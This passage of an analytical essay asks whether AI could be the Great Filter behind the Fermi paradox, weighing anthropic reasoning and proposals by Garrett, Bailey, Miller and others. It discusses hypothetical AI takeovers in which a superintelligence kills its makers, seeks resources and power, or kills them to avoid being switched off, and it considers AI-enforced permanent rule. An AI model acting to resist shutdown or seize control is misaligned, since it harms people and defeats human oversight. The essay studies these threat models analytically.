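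A commenter on the post objected that it uses the silence to test only one of its assumptions. We see no AIs that destroyed their makers, but we also see no civilisations that survived their AIs, which together suggest that few civilisations ever got this far. The commenter then argued the opposite from the same evidence. Among so many stars, some civilisations must have wanted to expand, but none has arrived, so something must have destroyed them all, and AI is a strong candidate. Neither argument works. The alarming one fails because the AI would want to expand as well. There may also never have been any civilisations for an AI to destroy, which undermines the post's reassuring argument.

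In *The Great Filter hypothesis*, Dougan (2026) suggests that falling birth rates may empty other planets, as they are beginning to empty ours, while machines take over the work. Since we don't see these machines colonising the galaxy, Dougan concludes that machines will never become conscious and will stop working once their makers are gone. Like the others, this inference depends on there having been many earlier civilisations. It also assumes that only a conscious machine would colonise anything, but a self-copying probe might spread without awareness, as Hanson's crabgrass does.

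Lewis is more careful, and gives an example in which the silence does not mean that AI is safe. A planet has a one in a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of surviving the invention of superintelligence. The sky would be silent, but AI would still be a terrible danger. Lewis still thinks the silence is "substantial evidence" for giving AI a smaller share of existential risk. In this example, it is substantial evidence only for someone who was already nearly sure that other intelligent life existed.

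### Why SIA makes AI look harmless

The last column of the table gives the probabilities under SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation. SIA multiplies the weight of each of the two crowded worlds by a million. The one with common takeovers stays near zero because its initial weight was so small. The one with rare takeovers gets nearly all the probability, so the probability that takeovers are common falls to about one in 100,000.

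"SIA says AI is no big threat", a 2010 blog post by Grace, uses this reasoning. If an AI is about to leave the Earth and remake the reachable universe, we must be the first civilisation in roughly our past light cone to get this far, since any earlier one would have overrun others or been overrun itself. If no such AI is coming, a great many civilisations may have reached our stage. SIA favours the second possibility by a factor equal to the extra past filter that the first requires. In the table, that filter is six orders of magnitude, and the 0.1 offsets one of them.

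Grace's title is misleading about our safety. She stresses that SIA makes all expansion less likely, whether it happens "horribly" or peacefully. In the world SIA favours, a million civilisations reached our stage and practically none of them spread. AI is no big threat in that world mainly because something else would probably destroy a civilisation first.

Under SSA, the answer again depends on the reference class. If AIs count as members, a takeover would fill the universe with them and make our early position highly unusual, so SSA makes a takeover much less likely. If only humans count, a takeover would end human history early and make our position in it typical, so SSA makes a takeover more likely, as in the Doomsday argument.

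The possibility that we are simulated weakens Grace's conclusion as much as it weakened the general argument for a filter ahead. If either the AI or its makers spread in both of the lonely worlds and run a million simulated civilisations at our stage, those worlds contain about as many observers like us as the crowded ones, and the probability that takeovers are common goes back to 0.48.

### Total risk and the risk from AI

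A filter ahead would change the mix of dangers but might not increase their total. The next table starts with invented odds, then updates them on the information that only one civilisation in a thousand gets from our stage to visible expansion. The update preserves the relative odds among outcomes that include visible expansion, and among those that don't.

| What happens to us | Before the news | After the news |
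|---|---|---|
| We expand under our own control | 30% | 0.04% |
| An AI displaces us and expands | 40% | 0.06% |
| A catastrophe leaves nothing that spreads | 15% | 50% |
| We survive and stay at home | 15% | 50% |

The total existential risk, which is the sum of the second and third rows, falls from 55% to 50%. It would have risen for someone who started with a lower estimate of the risk from AI. With 60% in the first row and 10% in the second, for example, the total would go from 25% to 50%. In both cases, the risk from an expanding AI and the chance that we expand ourselves almost disappear, and catastrophes that leave nothing behind become the main danger.

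According to Lewis, the more confident you are that the filter is ahead, the less you should fear an AI that spreads. Someone confident that such an AI is our main danger should therefore place more of the filter behind us. Under the formula, if the future filter is $F$ orders of magnitude, the chance of an expansive takeover can't exceed 10<sup>-F</sup>.

The economist James Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, assumes that we face at most one of two dangers, the Great Filter and an unfriendly AI. His Bayesian models show that convincing evidence for both could be better news than convincing evidence for only one.

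A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose there is a 60% chance that neither danger is real and a 20% chance for each. In one case in ten, some general error, perhaps a weakness for frightening arguments, produces evidence for both dangers whether or not either is real. Otherwise, a real danger always produces evidence of itself alone, and if neither is real, there is a 5% chance of false evidence for AI alone. Finding evidence only for AI would cut the chance that neither danger is real from 60% to 13%. Finding evidence for both would leave it at 60%, because only the general error can produce that combination, and the error is equally likely whether or not either danger is real.

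The result depends on the two kinds of evidence being wrong together. If their errors were independent, two warnings would indicate more danger than one. The two dangers also exclude each other only when the filter ahead is large. If that filter stops only nine civilisations in ten, the tenth still expands, and every such expansion could be an AI takeover.

In a 2020 lecture, Miller argued that a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, is unlikely to be a large part of the filter, because we would see its edge advancing. But he also considered an out-of-control AI a greater danger over the next few centuries than an alien attack, according to *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), a summary that he checked. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), he put our chance of surviving superintelligence at 10%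 to 40%. His main hope was that even an AI that didn't share our goals might find it useful to keep us alive. Someone who thinks that superintelligence will probably kill us, but that such an AI is unlikely to be a large part of the filter, should think that most of the filter is behind us.

### An AI too fast to see

Miller made an exception for an AI that spreads at the speed of light. A commenter on Lewis's post put numbers on the same objection. At 99.9% of the speed of light, a probe crosses the galaxy only about 100 years behind light that left at the same time. If a civilisation goes from detectable radio signals to superintelligence in less than 200 years, its neighbours have at most a few centuries to notice it. After that they are gone, so nobody sees an AI approaching, however common AIs are.

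The engineering is doubtful because nobody in the discussion had a convincing way to stop a probe at its destination, although particle accelerators already push single particles much closer to the speed of light than this. One commenter suggested letting the target's magnetic field slow the probe down. Another replied that a magnetic field pushes sideways on a moving charge and takes no energy from it.

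Better engineering wouldn't make AI a plausible filter, though. The exclusion argument rests on the observations that we see no AI approaching and that none has arrived. Great speed would explain why we see none approaching, but it makes the fact that none has arrived stronger evidence against AI as the filter. If such AIs were common in our galaxy, the first would have had to set out within the last 100,000 years, about one hundred-thousandth of the galaxy's age, or it would already be here.

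The commenter answered this too, arguing that people exist only on planets no AI has reached. All of them see an empty sky, so the empty sky is not evidence against fast-spreading AIs. But nearly all such people would live early in the history of the universe, before the AIs had used up the available planets, and we live billions of years into it. The commenter admitted to finding this worrying.

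If AIs spread fast enough, a takeover could still be likely for us despite the silence. As in the model of grabby civilisations, such AIs may have taken over regions so distant that neither their probes nor their light has reached us. Takeovers could then be the normal fate of a civilisation, and we would see no sign of them. The filter would still be whatever made civilisations so scarce that the nearest takeover was that far away, rather than the takeovers themselves.

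An AI might also spread slowly and quietly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines might drop the flags, heroic crews and imperial scale that appeal to humans, and still have good reasons to send out probes, archives and the seeds of new industry. Such an AI could have escaped our notice, but it would also have to be restrained. If it destroyed its makers to use their planet's matter for something else, it is hard to see why it would leave the Earth untouched.

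### Do current warnings about AI rely on the silence?

The exclusion argument would seriously undermine a fear of AI based on the empty sky, but few of the people who warn of an AI takeover seem to reason this way. One commenter on Lewis's post, writing as a member of the Singularity Institute's circle, replied that nobody there had ever thought unfriendly AI explained the Great Filter, since it makes the puzzle worse. The commenter suspected that critics assume people who fear AI must accept any argument that makes it sound more dangerous, and then count the failure of one such argument against the fear itself.

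Two of the best-known warnings of 2025 fit this description. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how AI might surpass humans at every task. They say they based the scenario on extrapolated trends, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasts that had turned out well. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They do not cite the apparent absence of alien civilizations as evidence.

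The ninth chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of a superintelligence that kills humanity, takes stars apart for their hydrogen and, hundreds of millions of years later, may meet another civilisation. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, explains that simple models suggest the universe may hold other civilisations very far away, and refers readers to the 2021 paper on grabby civilisations. The silence influences the story's ending but is not used as evidence that a superintelligence will kill humanity.

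Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in the book requires a very strong past filter. If nearly every civilisation at our stage eventually builds a superintelligence, and nearly every superintelligence spreads, then hardly any civilisation in our past light cone can have reached our stage. Good evidence that life and intelligence arise easily would therefore count against their argument. At present, the need for a strong past filter is only a small problem for their argument, because nobody knows how rarely life begins.

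The opposition between the two dangers also gives little reason to move effort away from AI risk. Precautions help most if the filter is behind us, and in that case the silence is not evidence against an AI takeover.

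## Proposals in which AI ends civilisations without spreading

AI can explain the silence only through a non-expansive AI catastrophe, in which AI ends or permanently stunts a civilisation and nothing spreads afterwards. Since 2023, several writers have proposed that AI is the Great Filter, but most say much more about how its makers die than about what happens to the AI.

### A race between AI and space travel

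The best-known of these proposals is Michael Garrett's *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). Garrett, a radio astronomer, assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI, which exposes them to two dangers. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups build it into their weapons, and it makes decisions so fast that a conflict may escalate into an unintended nuclear war, which could destroy the machines along with their makers. Later, a superintelligence might see living creatures as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

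Garrett thinks a species with several home planets would be much safer. If disaster struck one planet, the others could learn from it, and a remote outpost could test a dangerous AI without risking everyone. But he expects AI to come before such settlements. Better software mostly takes data and computing power, while settlers must cope with limited energy, weak materials and the harm space does to bodies. He cites predictions that AI could surpass us within a few decades, and thinks a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries. If other species develop the two technologies in the same order, nearly all of them collapse while they still live on only one planet.

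The order is plausible, but a second planet would protect a species better against war or disease than against a superintelligence. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that if people can reach a space colony, superintelligent machines can get there before them.

### Where the 200 years comes from

Garrett puts the lifetime of a technical civilisation at 100 to 200 years and uses this as $L$ in the Drake equation.

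| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable planets that form in the galaxy each year | 0.1 | Fairly well-established astronomy |
| Share of them that produce a technical civilisation | 0.1 | An assumption that Garrett calls optimistic |
| Lifetime of a technical civilisation, $L$ | 100–200 years | An assumption, taken from the scenario |
| Civilisations in the galaxy now, $N$ | 1–2 | The product of the three values above |

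Only the last figure is a result. The lifetime roughly matches our own timetable, with about a century of radio behind us and superintelligence perhaps a few decades away. It doesn't come from a model of war or AI.

Garrett rightly calls the result consistent with the failure of radio searches, but those searches give us no reason to prefer a lifetime of 200 years to one of 20,000. Most radio telescopes see only a tiny patch of sky at a time, so they would probably miss one or two civilisations in a whole galaxy. If $L$ were 20,000 years, the equation would give 200 civilisations, or one for every 500 million stars, which is still far too few for the recent UCLA search to rule out.

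The share in the second row of the table matters just as much. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the share were one in a billion, the galaxy would have produced about one civilisation in its history, leaving no others for AI to destroy.

Treating $L$ as the lifetime of a typical civilisation is also a problem, because $L$ is an average and a few long-lived exceptions can dominate it. If one civilisation in a million lasted a billion years, those exceptions alone would add 1,000 years to $L$, so an average of 200 years allows at most one in five million to last that long. Garrett's scenario doesn't rule out exceptions that rare. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) makes the related point that a few long-lived signals could be enough for us to detect one even if most civilisations don't last.

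### Why a short lifetime doesn't explain the missing colonies

With Garrett's values, a new technical civilisation appears about once a century. Let $r$ be this rate, $T$ the galaxy's age of about ten billion years, and $\epsilon$ the chance that a civilisation or its machines expand. Then

$$\text{civilisations signalling now} = rL \approx 1 \text{ to } 2, \qquad \text{expansions so far} = rT\epsilon \approx 10^8 \times \epsilon$$

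(The second number should be somewhat lower, because the first civilisations needed time to evolve.)

The lifetime $L$ appears only in the first formula. We can hear a civilisation only if its signals reach us while we are listening, so a hundred million civilisations could have come and gone without our noticing. Colonies that keep copying themselves would still be here whenever we started looking, and a single launch five billion years ago would have been enough to fill the galaxy. Since this hasn't happened, $\epsilon$ can't be much more than one in 100 million. If one AI in a million outlived its makers and spread, we should expect about a hundred waves of colonisation.

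If the makers of AI die out within 200 years, that explains why they haven't settled the galaxy, but their machines still could. Garrett writes that a machine civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and might spread throughout the galaxy. Since we see no such civilisation, he infers that something stops civilisations within a few centuries. Centauri Dreams objects that the 200 years may apply only to the biological makers, and that we should be able to see what their successors are doing. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) likewise argues that technology can outlive its creators and even their star. Garrett's virus scenario therefore makes the silence harder to explain, because it leaves the superintelligence intact. His war scenario explains the silence better, because war can destroy both the makers and their machines.

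Supporters have a good explanation for why an AI disaster could come before self-replicating probes on every planet. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* points out that such probes need AI to function. Every species must therefore develop some form of AI before it can launch them. The disaster would still have to strike almost every species that reached that stage.

### Bailey's process of elimination

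Bailey (2023), writing for intelligence analysts in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, arrives at AI by eliminating other candidates for the filter. Natural disasters seem too rare, given the limits on the rate of human extinction. A rare origin of life would make the Earth special, contrary to the Copernican principle. Climate change is slow enough for a species to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, and we have survived them for decades. That leaves newer technologies that are harder to control, AI in particular.

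The eliminations are weak. The limits on extinction apply to a species that already exists, so we can infer little from them about how often disasters prevent one from evolving. Because of the selection effect described earlier, the Copernican principle can't show that life begins easily. And the fact that one civilisation has survived nuclear weapons for eighty years is little evidence about the others.

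Bailey also gives a positive argument, which others call the "second species argument". Modern humans once shared the planet with Neanderthals, another intelligent species, and only we are left. An advanced AI would be a new competitor. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and power, so an AI would probably seek both, whatever its makers designed it to do.

This is a reason to fear AI, but also to expect it to leave its home planet, since most resources are in space. Bailey suggests that the filter may be an AI that is moving through the cosmos and exterminating any rivals that reveal themselves. Such an AI would have spread, so the objection to the Berserkers applies to it too. Bailey doesn't estimate a lifetime or test the idea against the absence of colonies.

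Bailey suggests that finding an alien AI with no sign of its makers would support the idea that AI is the Great Filter. Such a find would suggest that AIs can replace their makers, but it would also show that AIs can survive afterwards. The more of them survive, the harder it is to explain why none has colonised the galaxy.

### Disappearing instead of dying

A year later, Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, proposed that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived but hard for us to detect. He calls this a "transcendence filter". A civilisation becomes detectable when its technology reaches a level $K_{\min}$, and disappears again when it passes $K_{\max}$ and starts to use methods that we can't observe. If technology grows exponentially at a rate $\alpha$, the time in between is

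$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

Garrett assumes that a technology improves a millionfold between these two levels. That takes about 20 doublings, so the window lasts 20 times as long as one doubling:

| Doubling time of technology | Detectable for about |
|---|---|
| 100 years (before industry) | 2,000 years |
| 25 years (mid to late 20th century) | 500 years |
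| 5 years (early AI era) | 100 years |
| 1 year (superintelligence) | 20 years |

The millionfold improvement is a guess, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. An improvement of 10<sup>15</sup> would make the window only two and a half times as long. The doubling time matters much more, and it is hard to say what it means for technology as a whole to double.

Our own history gives the idea some support. Garrett (2026) notes in *SETI's blind spot* that a small number of powerful transmitters dominated the Earth's radio emissions from about 1930 to 1990, and that we have since moved to huge numbers of weak digital devices. Most searches still look for signals of the older type.

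However, this explains only why we hear nothing. Both papers recommend looking for waste heat and megastructures, which Garrett expects to last for millions of years. The surveys described earlier have found none. A superintelligence that took apart an asteroid belt would leave traces even if it communicated in ways we can't imagine. The proposal works only if advanced civilisations also use little energy or hide their use of it, and in that case they needn't have suffered any catastrophe.

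*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) has the same limitation. In its collapse-prone scenarios, civilisations fall and recover, and may be silent much of the time. That would help explain why radio searches have found no signals, but each recovery gives a civilisation another chance to expand.

### War and engineered disease

A catastrophe that destroyed both a civilisation and its AIs would avoid the problem of surviving AIs. AI could help cause one by speeding up a war, as Garrett describes, or by teaching many more people how to make a deadly pathogen.

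*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) shows how quickly small risks can add up. Suppose a million people in each civilisation could end it, and each person has a one in a billion chance per year of doing so. Half of all civilisations are gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10<sup>24</sup> is left after 56,000. That would account for Hanson's whole filter if civilisations took that long to expand.

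They might need much less time. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* gives a guess of 50 to 200 years until we have a self-extending space industry run by AI. At the risk in the example, 82% of civilisations would survive for 200 years. The next table shows how high the yearly risk must be to stop all but one of the hundred million civilisations implied by Garrett's values.

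| Time from the start of the danger to expansion | Yearly chance of ruin required |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 84% |
| 200 years | 9% |
| 1,000 years | 1.8% |
| 10,000 years | 0.2% |

An unusually reckless species could conceivably face a 9% annual risk for two centuries, but the proposal requires nearly every civilisation to face it. If one civilisation in a thousand faced a tenth of that risk, about 16,000 would survive.

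Supporters can reply that the biology of disease and the physics of bombs create similar dangers on every planet. They can also assume fewer past civilisations, which would lower the risk needed to explain the silence but put most of the filter in the past.

The catastrophe also has to be complete, because survivors could rebuild. A plague doesn't infect computers, so it can stop the machines only if they need people to keep them running.

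### Machines that fail without their makers

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argues that a transformative AI (TAI) that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations and replace the broken parts. Its processors would last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. AI Impacts, which published the essay, describes such an attack as a potential "murder-suicide".

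A far-sighted AI would wait until it could look after itself, so this route needs an AI capable enough to kill everyone but careless about what happens next. It also has to happen before AI can survive without humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when that will be. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, and in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) she considers it plausible within five to ten years. If that is typical, the period in which AIs can kill their makers but can't yet live without them may last less than a decade. Nearly every civilisation would then have to run an 84% risk of ruin in each of those years, as the first row of the table shows.

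Lee thinks AI might never become self-sufficient. If no machine ever can, AI will always depend on its makers, and it could end a civilisation without spreading at any time. But the same limit would rule out probes that copy themselves at other stars, because they must also work without their makers. That would help to explain the silence without any catastrophe.

Dougan's population forecast describes a slower version of this route. If women have 1.35 children on average in the long run, the forecast puts the human population at ten million in about 2550 and below 10,000 soon after the year 3000. That would give a civilisation with advanced AI several centuries to launch probes before its last members died. A single community that kept having larger families would also be enough to reverse the decline.

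### Permanent rule

AI might also keep a civilisation alive but permanently unable to expand. This possibility has received little detailed study. One reader of Centauri Dreams imagines AI monitors enforcing ever more complicated rules until the system reaches an impasse. A more deliberate version would be the worldwide tyranny in Bostrom's 2008 essay, if machines policed it.

Machines would remove some of the usual reasons tyrannies end. A human ruler dies and human guards can change sides, while an AI could keep exact copies of its instructions and watch everyone all the time. Supporters can add that the rule needn't last forever, only until its star makes the planet uninhabitable, which for the Earth is about a billion years away.

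A billion years of rule on each of a hundred million planets adds up to 10<sup>17</sup> years, in which there can be only about one failure. A failure is any revolt, error or change of policy that lets somebody expand. The rulers may also want to expand, because they fear rivals from other stars or because their own star is slowly brightening.

### AIs that stay at home

The last possibility is that AIs outlive their makers but have no wish to travel. Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that machine civilisations might last for billions of years and lead "quiet, contemplative lives". They argue that natural selection gave living things a reason to be aggressive but won't shape machines the same way. A contributor to the forum discussion *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* replies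 that the AIs would have to choose not to travel, or destroy themselves, every time.

Sergey Popov proposed a related idea in May 2026, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* summarises. He suggested that civilisations may stop wanting to colonise the galaxy as they hand their largest decisions to AI, because the main motives for colonising it were prestige and romance. The paper accepts this point about motives but doubts that every AI would refuse to send even a backup. A ten-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. Any AI that cared about its own survival, or about preserving knowledge, could therefore insure itself against a disaster at home using very little energy.

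Supporters' best answer is that a copy of an AI might become its rival. Messages between stars take years, so the original couldn't supervise a distant copy or be sure that it kept the same goals. Every AI would face this problem, whatever species built it. An AI might therefore never allow a colony and send only a few probes that can't copy themselves, which we could easily have missed.

But an AI that wanted as much of something as possible, such as computing power, might accept that risk. Bailey predicts conflict over resources, which would make this type especially likely among AIs that kill their makers. An AI might instead kill its makers only to stop them from switching it off, and want nothing more once it was safe. Even then, it would have a reason to send machines to watch other species, because they might build rivals.
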